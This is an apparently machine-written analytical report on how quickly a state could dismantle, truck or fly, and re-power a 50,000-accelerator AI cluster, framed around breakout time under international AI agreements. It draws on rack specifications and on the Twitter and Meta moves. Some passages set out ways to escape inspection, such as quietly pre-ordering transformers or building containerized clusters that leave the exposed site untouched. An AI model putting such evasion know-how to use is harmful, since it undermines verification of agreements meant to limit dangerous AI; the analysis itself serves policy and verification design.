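# How fast AI accelerators can be moved or installed in containerized data centers

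## What has to move when an AI cluster moves

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the heavy arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, but other companies have their own designs, such as Google's TPU. To train a large model, a developer connects tens of thousands of accelerators into a cluster, with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. The largest clusters draw as much electricity as a small city, and they need cooling water, switches and optical cable as much as they need chips. Owners normally leave a cluster in place until the hardware is obsolete, but it is physically possible to move one or to install the same computing power elsewhere. The time either takes depends mostly on what the destination already has.

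The time a move takes matters for a family of proposed international agreements on AI. States would leave large data centers open to observation, inspection or attack, so that a state that broke the terms could lose them. A data center on such terms is an exposed site. The threat of losing it deters a state only while the accelerators stay there and the state has no equal cluster running elsewhere. If a state could empty an exposed site and be training again two weeks later, its rivals would have less than two weeks to notice, agree on what they were seeing and act, whereas nine months would give them time to negotiate. Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to leave an agreement until it has the forbidden capability working. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for a bomb.

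### From the chip to the building

Nvidia's current flagship is the Vera Rubin NVL72. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported in July that racks of it were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. A rack is a cabinet roughly the size of a large refrigerator. According to Nvidia, this one holds 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two general-purpose processors (CPUs). Nine more trays hold switches, which connect the 72 GPUs through about 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack. These connections are fast enough for the 72 GPUs to behave as one very large accelerator, so the industry now ships and installs whole racks. A single tray is of little use outside the rack because it draws current from a metal bar in the rack and coolant from the rack's pipes.

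The H100 rack of 2024 was less tightly integrated. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) describes a tour of the cluster of about 100,000 H100 GPUs that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis. Supermicro, which made the racks, sponsored the article. Each rack holds eight servers with eight GPUs each, for a total of 64. A coolant distribution unit at the bottom of the rack pumps liquid through it and transfers the heat to the building's cooling water. Eight racks make a group of 512 GPUs, and a hall holds about 25,000 GPUs.

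Connections between racks use optical fiber instead of the copper used within them. The switches, cables and optical parts that join the racks are called the network fabric. Each server in Colossus has nine 400-gigabit links, so a cluster of 50,000 GPUs with the same number of links per server would have about 56,000 links leaving its servers, not counting those between switches. Installers at Colossus labeled each fiber and cut it to length, so the old cables may not fit a hall with a different layout.

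Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs (Nvidia's 2024 generation) at Meta. The cluster's network has three layers of switches. Their planning figures come to 5.75 switches for every 72 GPUs, or about 4,000 for a cluster of 50,000. They also considered moving installed racks to even out the electrical load, but ruled it out for the accelerator racks as "not practical" because crews would have to lay the fiber again. This was a commercial judgment that weighed disruption to a working cluster against recovering some of the 5 to 10 percent of power that the uneven layout left unused. It is weak evidence about what a state in a hurry could do, but it suggests that cabling would be an awkward part of any move.

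All this wiring exists because training is synchronous. Each accelerator works on its own share of the data or of the model, exchanges results with the others, and waits until all of them have the same update before it starts the next step. A run repeats this many thousands of times, and each step takes as long as the slowest chip needs. Ardestani and colleagues explain that reducing power to a single GPU can hold up the entire job while the rest idle. A relocated cluster with a few dirty connectors or one overheating rack can therefore lose much more than the output of the affected chips.

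Halls and buildings vary more than racks do. Meta's cluster occupies five buildings of about 30 MW each, with four halls per building, which works out to roughly 4,000 GPUs per hall. Fifty thousand accelerators would fill two halls in Memphis or about twelve at Meta.

The site has to supply something at each of these levels, starting with the floor. HPE lists Nvidia's 2025 model, the GB300 NVL72, at about 3,300 lb (1.5 tonnes) with coolant. Its footprint is 0.64 square meters, so it loads the floor at about 2.3 tonnes per square meter. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* favors a concrete slab for dense racks over the raised floors of older data centers. HPE's rack also needs eight separate electrical feeds, and one large coolant distribution unit can serve at most eight racks.

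Liquid carries away about 90 percent of the rack's heat, according to Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*, and the room's air removes the rest. The rack needs 59 liters of coolant a minute if the coolant arrives at 25°C, and three times as much at 45°C. The hall also needs cable trays and air handling, and the building needs switchboards and pumps. The site needs outdoor equipment to shed the heat, a fiber connection, and a grid supply or generators large enough to power everything.

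### Fifty thousand accelerators in tonnes and megawatts

Published weights for the H100 rack cover only its parts. Supermicro's *AI Training SuperServer SYS-421GE-TNHR2-LCC* (2026), the data sheet for the eight-GPU server, gives a weight of 80 kg, so the eight servers in a rack weigh 640 kg. The cabinet, coolant unit, pipes and rear-door radiator probably bring the total to about a tonne. Each server has four 5,250-watt power supplies, two of them spare, so a rack can draw at most 84 kW. Meta plans for about 1.1 kW per GPU in its own H100 racks, and 64 GPUs at that rate would draw 71 kW. AIwire (2023) reported a cooling capacity of 80 kW for Supermicro's rack coolant unit, which is between those two figures.

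The Vera Rubin NVL72 weighs roughly 4,000 lb (1.8 tonnes). Published figures for its power differ. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a server maker's guide, lists a draw starting at about 190 kW per rack, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling for 227 kW, and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives up to 240 kW. Some of the difference probably comes from power settings, since an owner can run the same rack a little slower on much less electricity.

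| | H100 rack (2024) | GB300 NVL72 (2025) | Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per rack | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Weight per rack | about 1 t (estimate) | 1.5 t | 1.8 t |
| Power per rack | 71–84 kW | 132 kW, peak 155 kW | 190–240 kW |
| Racks for 50,000 accelerators | about 780 | 695 | 695 |
| Weight of those racks | about 780 t | about 1,040 t | about 1,260 t |
| Power of those racks | 55–66 MW | 92 MW, peak 108 MW | 132–167 MW |

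An owner might not have to move all of that weight. The compute and switch trays in Lenovo's GB300 rack together weigh 675 kg, less than half of HPE's figure for a full rack. If empty racks of the same model were ready at the destination, the owner could move only the trays, which would weigh about 470 tonnes for 50,000 accelerators, but this would take much more handling.

The power figures in the table understate what a whole site needs because they leave out the network, storage and cooling plant. Meta's planners estimated that 150 MW would support 108,000 H100s, which scales to 69 MW for 50,000. The GB200 cluster that Meta built uses about 1.8 kW per GPU with everything included, or 90 MW for 50,000. For Vera Rubin, Supermicro allots 5 MW to every 1,152 GPUs, or about 217 MW for 50,000. A site with just enough power for 50,000 H100s could therefore run only about 16,000 Vera Rubin GPUs.

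A cluster also includes racks without GPUs. Nvidia's standard block of 40 Vera Rubin racks has 1,152 GPUs, which fill only 16 NVL72 racks. The other 24 hold switches, storage, CPUs and chips for running finished models. At that ratio, 50,000 GPUs come with more than 1,000 extra racks, though a cluster used only for training could do without some of them. Meta's design needs even more floor space. It splits 72 GPUs between two racks and puts four cooling cabinets beside them, so it uses six cabinets for the GPUs that Nvidia's design fits in one. This arrangement let Meta use ordinary air-cooled buildings.

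Chip counts are a poor guide to capability because one new accelerator does the work of several old ones. Computing power is therefore usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply it. Ardestani and colleagues rate a GB200 at 2.4 H100s for large training runs, at the reduced power setting that Meta chose, so 50,000 GB200s are 120,000 H100-equivalents. Matching 50,000 H100s takes only about 20,800 GB200s, which would fit in 290 NVL72 racks and use about 38 MW.

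The estimate for Rubin is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) puts the chip's training speed at 3.5 times that of Blackwell, the GB200's family, which would make it equivalent to about eight H100s. But that equivalence comes from multiplying Meta's estimate for a real workload by a peak figure for low-precision arithmetic, so the true gain may well be smaller. Even at half the gain, fewer than 200 Vera Rubin racks would replace the 780 racks of H100s.

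### Three routes to a working cluster elsewhere

The fastest option appears to be moving the existing racks to a site that already has foundations, power, heat rejection and fiber. The operator then only has to remove, transport, reconnect and test the racks. However, someone must build the site in advance, and a site with 100 MW of power and cooling but no computers may attract attention.

The racks can instead go to a powered shell, a building that has an electricity supply but lacks the cooling and fittings that AI racks need. The transport is the same but matters much less, because the 1,000 tonnes of racks can't run until crews have installed pipes, coolant distribution units, electrical distribution and perhaps a stronger floor.

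An owner can also leave the old cluster where it is and install new accelerators in containerized data centers, which are transportable enclosures fitted at a factory with computing racks and their power and cooling equipment. Nvidia plans to supply one with the manufacturer Foxconn. Nothing would leave the exposed site, so inspectors there would have nothing to see. The constraint is the supply of chips. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) put Nvidia's December shipments at more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks, or 72,000 GPUs. Fifty thousand accelerators are about three weeks of that output. However, it goes to large cloud companies and newer AI cloud firms, and a state could hardly divert three weeks' worth unnoticed. A state that had put chips aside in advance would not face that problem.

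### What counts as finished

Once the racks are in place with power and coolant connected, a data center can look finished to a visitor or in satellite images well before the move is complete. It may not have run a single job. The first jobs can start soon afterwards on a few racks or in one hall, which is enough for small experiments and for inference (running models that are already trained).

Getting the whole cluster to train one model at its former speed is a much stricter standard, because the slowest chip slows all the others. StorageReview's *Supermicro Liquid-Cooling Solutions are Ready for AI* (2024) reported that Supermicro tests its liquid-cooled systems at server, rack and cluster level. But a cluster test covers only the cabling in place at the time, so the owner has to repeat it after a move.

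Published construction times often don't make clear which event they count to. Kennedy gives 122 days for Colossus without naming the event, and when he visited, the machines were already training models while crews worked on the next expansion. For breakout time, the right end point depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids training runs above a certain size, the end point is when a cluster of that size trains steadily. If it forbids running powerful existing models at scale, the end point could come as soon as the first few halls are working.

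## Taking racks out and carrying them to another site

An organized crew could probably take the 695 racks of a 50,000-accelerator GB300 cluster out of a building in four to seven days. If each truck left once it was full, the last rack would reach a site 1,000 km away about a day after it left. This estimate comes from equipment manuals and arithmetic, roughly checked against two large moves of other kinds of racks. It assumes that the crew has enough pumps, crates and trucks, and that the new site can receive the racks when they arrive.

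### Before the power goes off

The owner can do much of the work while the cluster is still training, starting with copying the data. A training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which holds everything it needs to resume after an interruption, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a running record of recent adjustments. A common training setup needs about 14 bytes per parameter, so the checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model is about 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could send that to the new site in about 20 minutes. A petabyte of training data would take about 22 hours over the same link, but the owner can send it days ahead. Once the last checkpoint is safe, stopping the jobs takes minutes, and having more people to move the racks doesn't shorten this step.

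Someone also has to make sure the records match the machines. *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper*, by Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues, advises owners to collect each device's documents and check them against its identification number before switching it off. Otherwise, nobody may know later which password or known fault belongs to which machine. They wrote the guide for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs.

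The most important record for an AI cluster is probably the wiring map, because the network software is configured with each link at a particular port. A well-run site already has the map in a database. If the map were out of date, checking 56,000 links at two minutes each would take about 1,900 person-hours, or 19 hours for 100 people. The crew could check them during what looked like routine maintenance. The owner could also have crates built and trucks hired in advance, so work on the move could begin before the shutdown.

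### From power-down to the loading dock

Nvidia's *Rack Reboot Sequence* lists the steps for shutting down an NVL72 rack. The operator shuts down the compute trays, then the switches that link the GPUs, and then cuts power to the power shelves, which convert the building's current for the rack. The capacitors in the power supplies need at least three minutes to discharge. Nvidia wrote these steps for a reboot, but a removal would presumably begin the same way. Software can send the commands to hundreds of racks at once, so a whole cluster might be off within an hour or two.

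Crews then disconnect each rack. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend disconnecting the power first, then the network and finally the coolant, the reverse of the installation order. With the power off, spilled coolant can't short a live circuit.

The power cables are thick and fit tightly. Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack*, a service instruction for the GB300 NVL72, warns that pulling one out may take two people. The cluster has about 5,560 of them, eight per rack. The optical cables are much easier to unplug, though technicians should cap the connectors to keep dust out. If the new site has its own fiber, the old optical cables can stay behind. The thousands of copper cables inside each rack stay plugged in, which is a major reason to move racks whole.

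Handling the coolant takes longer. Technicians close the valves between the rack and the building's pipes, disconnect the hoses, and then either drain the rack or ship it full. In Lenovo's procedure for replacing a manifold, one of the two upright pipes that carry coolant to and from the trays, a technician removes all the trays and then empties the pipe with about ten minutes of compressed air. A rack with its trays in place also has coolant in the cold plates, the metal blocks that draw heat from the chips, and emptying those would probably take much longer.

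Gonzalez and colleagues recommend preparing a rack for transport by flushing its manifolds and cold plates, draining them until almost no moisture remains, filling them with pressurized nitrogen and capping every port. The nitrogen prevents corrosion and microbial growth, and it makes leaks easier to find because a leaking rack loses pressure.

Draining the coolant takes equipment as well as labor. Lenovo's tool list includes an air compressor, a transfer pump, two 30-liter containers, hoses and adapters. An owner that repairs racks one at a time has little reason to keep more than a few sets of these tools, but would need dozens to empty a hall in a few days. Leaving the coolant in avoids the need for this equipment and saves time on arrival, but makes the journey riskier.

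Workers would then have to pack the racks. For long-distance moves of ordinary racks, Dell tells owners to restore the rack to the configuration in which they received it, use the original packaging or an equivalent, and bolt the rack to a pallet. Few data centers are likely to have kept hundreds of empty crates, so someone would have to make new ones. In the service manual for the DGX GB200, its own version of the previous NVL72, Nvidia refers owners to its support staff for help with moving the system, which a state that was breaking an agreement might not get.

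A full GB300 rack on four casters puts about 375 kg on each wheel if the weight is evenly spread. On an older raised floor, the crew may have to lay metal plates along the route. HPE's rack is 2.5 meters tall, so every doorway has to be at least that high. Dell limits ramps to 10 degrees.

Racks are also getting heavier. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* describes a Meta rack that is too heavy for casters and, according to a Meta executive, weighs as much as an African elephant. Meta had to develop a new type of tug to move it. The company expects to need racks for up to 256 accelerators by the third quarter of 2027. Movers would have fewer racks to carry, but a crew with hired pallet jacks probably couldn't move them.

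### How far more crews would help

The manuals describe most of these tasks but give no times for them, so the paces in the table are assumptions for a trained crew working on GB300 racks.

| Step | Assumed pace | Total for 695 racks | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop jobs and power down | one sequence for the whole site | 1–2 hours | fixed waits |
| Unplug power and network | 1 minute per network cable, 10 person-minutes per power cable | about 1,900 person-hours | workers, until the aisles are full |
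| Flush, drain and fill with nitrogen | 2 hours per rack with one set of pumps | about 1,400 hours of pump use | sets of pumps and people who can use them |
| Pack and roll to the dock | 5 person-hours per rack | about 3,500 person-hours | workers, then doors and elevators |
| Load | 15 minutes per rack at each dock | about 175 dock-hours | loading docks |

If each set of pumps needs two people and each dock needs four, the whole job takes roughly 9,000 person-hours. A hundred people on duty around the clock would finish in a little under four days, which requires at least 300 workers in three shifts. Twenty sets of pumps could finish the draining in about three days, and four docks could finish the loading in about two. These steps can overlap because one crew can load the first rows while another drains the next. A week is a reasonable allowance for broken equipment, tired people and racks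 stuck in doorways.

Doubling the number of workers, pumps and docks would in principle halve the time. Workers are the easiest to add, and an owner can buy pumps in advance. Docks are part of the building, but a crew could improvise with forklifts and temporary ramps at other doors. A cluster spread over twelve halls in several buildings has an advantage over one packed into two large halls because it has more aisles and exits.

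### Twitter's Sacramento racks

A far less organized crew has come close to this pace. In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, wanted to close a rented Sacramento data center that cost $100 million a year and move its servers to Portland. Walter Isaacson told the story in his biography of Musk, which Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally ...* quotes. The hall held about 5,200 racks, each holding 30 computers and weighing about 2,500 lb (1.1 tonnes). A manager told Musk that a safe exit would take six to nine months. The Sacramento site was still serving users, and the Portland rooms needed upgrades because their racks and power supply were different.

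Musk gave her 90 days, then flew to Sacramento and started the move himself. The hall's staff told him he needed one set of contractors to lift the floor panels and another to disconnect the cables and earthquake bracing underneath. He opened the floor with a pocket knife and unplugged a rack. When the team had four racks on a truck, NTT, which owned the building, ordered them to stop. The work soon resumed with a moving company that charged a tenth as much as the one NTT wanted.

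According to Business Insider, the movers used every truck the team could find in Sacramento and moved more than 700 racks in three days. Asia Business Daily's *Moving?* dates the start of the move to the day after Christmas. Twitter's infrastructure staff moved the remaining racks in January.

Fifty thousand GB300 accelerators would fill almost exactly 700 racks, the same number the movers took out for Twitter. Twitter's racks were lighter, but together they still weighed about 800 tonnes. The movers took out more than 230 racks a day, and at that rate emptying the whole hall would have taken a little over three weeks.

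They moved this fast partly by skipping precautions. The racks traveled without crates or padding, held by store-bought straps. The team learned too late that it should have erased the users' data first, so it padlocked the trucks and kept going. An owner of AI racks might avoid the delay of erasing data, because HPE offers self-encrypting drives that can travel with the data locked. When NTT warned that parts of the floor could bear only 500 lb, Musk replied that a 2,000-lb rack on four wheels puts only 500 lb on each. Musk's cousin James, who helped run the move, said that everything reached Portland safely. That is an encouraging sign that racks can survive rough handling, but it doesn't establish how many of the servers still worked.

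Days after the shutdown, Twitter had an outage of several hours. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter reportedly closes Sacramento data center as part of cost-cutting initiative* (2022) cited three people familiar with the company's systems who thought Sacramento could have served as a backup. Techdirt describes repeated failures over the following months. Musk later called the shutdown a mistake and said nobody had told him that Twitter's software contained 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento. Code that relied on those references could fail once the site was gone.

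Much of this trouble came from moving a live service. A training cluster can stop for two weeks, and far fewer outside programs depend on it. The manager's figure of six to nine months is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI move would take, though her point that the rooms in Portland weren't ready is still relevant.

In other ways, Twitter's move was easier than moving an AI cluster. The hall appears to have been air-cooled, so there was no coolant to drain. A web server can also do useful work as soon as it has power and a network connection, while an AI rack can't contribute to a large training run until the network fabric around it works. The Sacramento move is therefore good evidence of how fast people can roll heavy cabinets onto trucks, but not of how long an AI cluster would take to restart.

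### Meta's five emptied data centers

Meta's move was larger and much better planned. The company built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each in late 2023 and then wanted one several times larger, so it emptied five working data centers and installed 129,000 H100s in them. Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president, explained in a talk covered in Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025) that the five buildings stood side by side and together had enough power and cooling. According to The Information, a team of specialists replaced racks of CPUs and similar chips with racks of GPUs on Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

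*Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025), which quotes Song, gives the fullest account of the physical work. Meta moved thousands of racks. It redesigned its loading docks, built new robots to carry 1,000 lb (450 kg) racks, and developed packaging that needed no crates. It also quadrupled the networking in the five buildings, replaced fiber, and dug trenches to connect them. Song and Meta both say only that the work took "a matter of months."

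Meta probably brought in about 8,000 GPU racks. Lockwood lists 1,536 racks for each of the earlier clusters in *Meta's H100 clusters*, or 16 GPUs per rack, so 129,000 GPUs would fill about 8,060. If the job took six months, Meta installed around 45 racks a day, a fifth of the rate at which Twitter's movers took them out. Meta had purpose-built robots and far more money, so moving the racks is very unlikely to have been what slowed it down. The network, the supply of new GPUs, and the need to shift live services elsewhere without users noticing are more likely causes. A state in a hurry might accept interruptions that Meta wouldn't, but it would still need the network.

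The work on docks and packaging supports the assumption that both become bottlenecks when racks move by the thousand. But robots built for 1,000-lb racks would be little use for GB300 racks, which weigh more than three times as much. Most of the hardware that left the buildings also seems to have been ordinary servers, while the accelerators came in. Neither Meta's conversion nor Twitter's move involved taking apart a working AI cluster and rebuilding it somewhere else, so they provide almost no evidence about whether installed accelerators would survive a move.

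### Trucks and aircraft

Packed racks are heavy for their size, so a truck reaches its weight limit before it runs out of floor space. Dell (2025) lists its NVL72 rack at 1.59 tonnes with coolant, slightly more than HPE's. A crate adds to that. Teradata, which makes data-storage systems, uses crates for its cabinets that weigh about 180 kg and take up 1 by 1.5 meters of floor. A GB300 rack in a similar crate would weigh about 1.8 tonnes, and 695 of them would weigh about 1,200 tonnes.

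An ordinary American tractor-trailer can carry about 20 tonnes, so it reaches its weight limit with 11 such crates, although its floor has room for 20. A Boeing 747-400 freighter can lift about 113 tonnes, including about four tonnes of pallets and nets. The racks would have to stand on the main deck, which has about three meters of headroom, because the lower holds are too shallow.

| | H100 rack | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
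|---|---|---|---|
| Racks for 50,000 accelerators | about 780 | 695 | 695 |
| Packed weight per rack | 1.2 t | 1.8 t | 2.0 t |
| Racks per truck | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Truckloads | 49 | 64 | 70 |
| Racks per 747-400 freighter | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Flights | 9 | 12 | 13 |

Real loads would probably be smaller. The inside of a trailer is only about 2.7 meters high, so HPE's rack on its pallet would barely fit, and careful shippers leave space for bracing. With eight racks per truck, the GB300 cluster would need 87 loads. The table counts only the GPU racks. An owner that also took the switches, storage and other supporting racks might need twice as many trucks.

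These are still small numbers for a large haulage company. A truck with two drivers covers 1,000 km in about 12.5 hours at an average of 80 km/h. If loading and unloading take three hours each, a round trip takes 31 hours. A crew that emptied the site in four days would fill 16 trucks a day, so 21 trucks would be enough. Adding more would barely speed up the move unless the crew also removed the racks faster.

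Aircraft make sense mainly for crossing oceans. Over 1,000 km, driving to the airport, building pallets, loading the aircraft and reversing those steps at the other end would use up the time saved by flying. Each extra transfer also adds a risk of dropping equipment. With a 12-hour flight and four hours at each end for loading and unloading, four freighters could carry the whole cluster in about three and a half days, while a ship would normally take weeks.

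Moving only the trays into empty racks at the new site would cut a GB300 cluster's freight to 24 truckloads, not counting packaging. But removing the 18,765 trays would alone take about 6,300 person-hours at 20 minutes each. Lenovo's instructions for removing a compute tray call for Lenovo's own kits to drain the tray and supply it with nitrogen, so technicians would have to drain thousands of trays individually instead of 695 racks. Moving only the trays might suit a building with weak floors or low doors. Elsewhere, the extra handling would probably take more time than the lighter load saves.

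### Damage, cold and borders

Server makers usually state a shock limit as a peak acceleration lasting a few milliseconds, and they set a higher limit for when the machine is off. A bare server's limit is a poor guide to how much shock a full rack can survive in an improvised crate. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend shock and vibration tests that match the way the rack will travel, with coolant inside if it will ship that way. A factory can run such tests for its standard packaging, but an owner in a hurry would have to rely on padding and air suspension without testing whether they protect the rack.

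The joints are the most likely weak points. Gonzalez and colleagues tell inspectors to look for damaged hoses and couplings, loose electrical connectors and broken wiring, and recommend a gas pressure test to find leaks caused by the journey. A change of altitude alone may slightly lower the pressure in a nitrogen-filled rack, but a complete loss of pressure suggests a leak. The trays can also be damaged. Meta found that trays weighing 60 to 70 lb tend to sag in the middle unless reinforced, and Lenovo's GB300 compute tray weighs 64 lb.

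Temperature may determine whether the owner can ship racks with coolant inside. According to Lenovo Press, a GB300 rack that is switched off tolerates −40 to 70°C when filled with pressurized nitrogen, but the lower limit rises to 10°C with the usual mixture of water and propylene glycol. In winter, racks filled with coolant would therefore need heated trucks and heated storage. Nvidia also warns in the manual for its liquid-cooled Spectrum-6 network switches that completely filled systems are sensitive to temperature changes in transport and storage.

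Damage rates are hard to estimate for racks this new, so a plan has to allow for a range. If 1 percent of the racks arrived unusable, the owner would lose seven racks and about 500 GPUs. At 5 percent, the loss would be 35 racks and about 2,500 GPUs. The cluster could still train at nearly its former speed if testing found the bad racks and the operator left them out of the run.

Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to 2 percent of the order. For this cluster that would be about 250 compute trays containing 1,000 GPUs, enough to cover a fair amount of damage if only trays were damaged. A cracked manifold is much worse, because a technician has to remove every tray, power shelf and internal cable cartridge in the rack to replace it. It may be quicker to leave that rack out of the cluster.

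Some machines would fail even if transport did not damage them. Gonzalez and colleagues caution that nobody can guarantee an old device will start again after it has been turned off. This matters more for a cluster of H100s that has run continuously since 2024 than for one installed last month.

A move within one country need not involve customs delays. A shipment across a border needs paperwork in both countries, and American export controls restrict where advanced Nvidia accelerators can go, including later transfers between foreign countries. A government that had decided to break an agreement could let its own racks leave without customs checks and ignore the American rules, but the receiving state would still have to let them in and would then know about the move.

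## Supplying electricity at the new site

A crew could move the whole cluster to the new site in little more than a week, and the racks will stand idle if the electricity supply isn't ready by then. Some sites have enough power from the first day, but a developer that applies for a new grid connection in the usual way may wait five years or more. Rented gas turbines can provide power much sooner than a new connection. xAI had about 245 MW of them running in Mississippi within roughly three months of buying the site.

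Fifty thousand GB300 accelerators need about 120 MW, including cooling. The racks alone draw 92 MW. Switches, storage and other support machines add perhaps 10 percent, and cooling and electrical losses add another 15 to 20 percent. The same number of H100s would need a little over half as much power, and Vera Rubins nearly twice as much.

### From the power line to the rack

Electricity for a load this large usually arrives over a transmission line at a high voltage, such as 138,000 volts, which keeps the current low. Delivering 120 MW takes about 530 amperes at that voltage, but about 175,000 amperes at the 415 volts common in data halls. The site therefore lowers the voltage in stages as the power gets closer to the racks.

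The first stage is a substation, where large transformers bring the voltage down to between 10,000 and 35,000 volts. If there are three transformers, each rated at 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts), any two can carry the whole load. Each weighs around 100 tonnes and needs its own foundation. An owner in a hurry could install only two and accept that one failure would shut down half the cluster.

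The power next passes through switchgear, cabinets of circuit breakers that divide it among the buildings and cut off any branch with a fault. Cables then carry it to 50 or 60 smaller transformers beside the halls, which lower the voltage to 415 volts. Low-voltage switchboards feed busways, enclosed metal bars above the rows of racks, and electricians tap these wherever a rack stands. Inside the rack, power shelves supply direct current at about 50 volts, and the rack's busbar carries up to 2,600 amperes to the trays.

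Most data centers also have batteries, called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), that take over the moment the grid fails, and diesel generators that start a little later. Data centers typically aim to have power at least 99.999 percent of the time, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). A training run doesn't need such reliable power, because after an outage the operator can restart it from the last checkpoint and lose minutes or hours of work. A state could therefore leave out the generators and keep batteries only for the pumps, controls and data storage.

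An older building may have enough power but be unable to deliver it to the racks. A rack of Nvidia's 2020 generation drew about 13 kW, according to the IEA, and a current one draws ten times as much, so the busways and feeds would need replacing. If each of the 60 small transformers takes 300 person-hours to install with its switchboard, and each of the 5,560 rack feeds takes two, the total is about 29,000 person-hours, or two and a half weeks for 200 electricians working 60-hour weeks. With testing and the usual mistakes, one to two months seems realistic, provided the equipment is already in a warehouse.

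On-site turbines and large engines usually produce medium voltage, so a generating plant close to the halls can feed the switchgear directly, without a substation or its large transformers. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) shows medium-voltage lines carrying power across the state border from xAI's turbines to its second Memphis data center.

### The wait for equipment

Large transformers are the slowest part of a substation to buy. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the average wait at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 44 weeks for switchgear. The IEA put the average for transformers at two to three years in 2026. PwC analysts quoted by pv magazine (2026) mentioned up to four years for high-capacity units, while Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.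 These estimates probably cover different sizes. A 75 MVA unit is mid-sized for the industry, so about two years is a fair guess. The smaller transformers beside the halls are easier to find. Power Magazine cited an estimated shortfall of 10 percent for distribution units in 2025, compared with 30 percent for power transformers.

New gas turbines take even longer. Wood Mackenzie reported six-year lead times in 2026, with 110 GW on order at the end of 2025 and factories able to build 60 to 70 GW a year. GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy quoted lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

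Most of that backlog has limited relevance to a moved cluster, because the largest turbines produce several hundred megawatts each and need a permanent power station around them. Utility Dive gave a wait of 18 to 36 months for small turbines. Data center developers were also turning to the second-hand market by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026).

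All of these waits apply to a buyer who starts today. A state that expected to leave an agreement could order two or three transformers years ahead, and the order would look like an ordinary utility purchase.

### Sites that already have a connection

The quickest way to get electricity is to use capacity that another user can give up. In a sample that the IEA cites, large cloud companies' data centers used an average of 75 percent of their grid-connected capacity, and smaller rented facilities used 57 percent. At 75 percent, a 480 MW campus would have an average of 120 MW to spare. Less would be available at peak times, and the spare capacity may be spread over many halls. Switching off other computers is a more dependable way to free up power, and Meta did this when it emptied five data centers for its H100s. A government could force a cloud company to do the same in a day if it accepted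 the disruption.

Heavy industrial sites have the largest grid connections outside the data center business. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 MWh per tonne, so one that produces 100,000 tonnes a year draws about 160 MW continuously. Bitcoin miners have reused the connection of a closed Alcoa smelter at Rockdale, Texas. The substation and its large transformers would be in place at such a site, but everything from the medium-voltage switchgear to the racks would probably have to be new.

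An ordinary factory may have a much smaller electricity supply. Colossus occupies a former Electrolux appliance plant in Memphis, which had only about 8 MW when xAI moved in. The local utility raised this to about 50 MW within months. A 150 MW connection took roughly a year, and xAI ran the cluster on gas turbines in the meantime.

A year is fast for a new grid connection. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years in many jurisdictions. In Texas, large users had requested more than 230 GW by January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 GW. Many of those projects will never be built, but the grid operator still has to study them. If a connection needs new transmission lines, the IEA estimates that planning, permitting and building them can take 5 to 15 years.

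### Generating power on the site

Trailer-mounted gas turbines are the best-tested way to avoid the queue. Many are adapted from aircraft engines and arrive largely assembled, so the crew mainly has to level the ground and connect fuel and cables. Supplying 120 MW takes at least four 35 MW units. If each works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, all four run at once only 81 percent of the time. With a fifth unit, at least four run 98 percent of the time, and with a sixth, 99.8 percent.

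Commercial developers want more reliability than that. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own turbines has to install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it needs, and doubts that on-site gas is faster than waiting for the grid. That doubt is about companies trying to buy gigawatts of new turbines in a crowded market. The argument is much weaker for a state that needs 175 MW for a few months and can rent or seize the turbines. The state could also tolerate a turbine failure that left the site short of power, because the operator could slow the chips until a mechanic fixed the turbine.

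Fuel is harder to improvise. At 35 percent efficiency, 120 MW of turbines would burn about 0.8 million cubic meters of natural gas a day, which requires a large pipeline nearby. Some turbines can also burn diesel, but generating 120 MW this way would take about 820,000 liters a day, or 25 tanker truckloads. Deliveries on that scale are feasible for weeks, though expensive and easy to notice.

Reciprocating engines work like truck engines and come in many sizes. About 50 container-sized units of 2.5 MW each would supply the cluster, with a few more as spares. New ones probably take a year or more to arrive, but thousands of similar machines already serve as backup generators at data centers and hospitals. A government could collect them within weeks, although many owners' permits allow only brief use and running 50 diesels would badly pollute the surrounding air.

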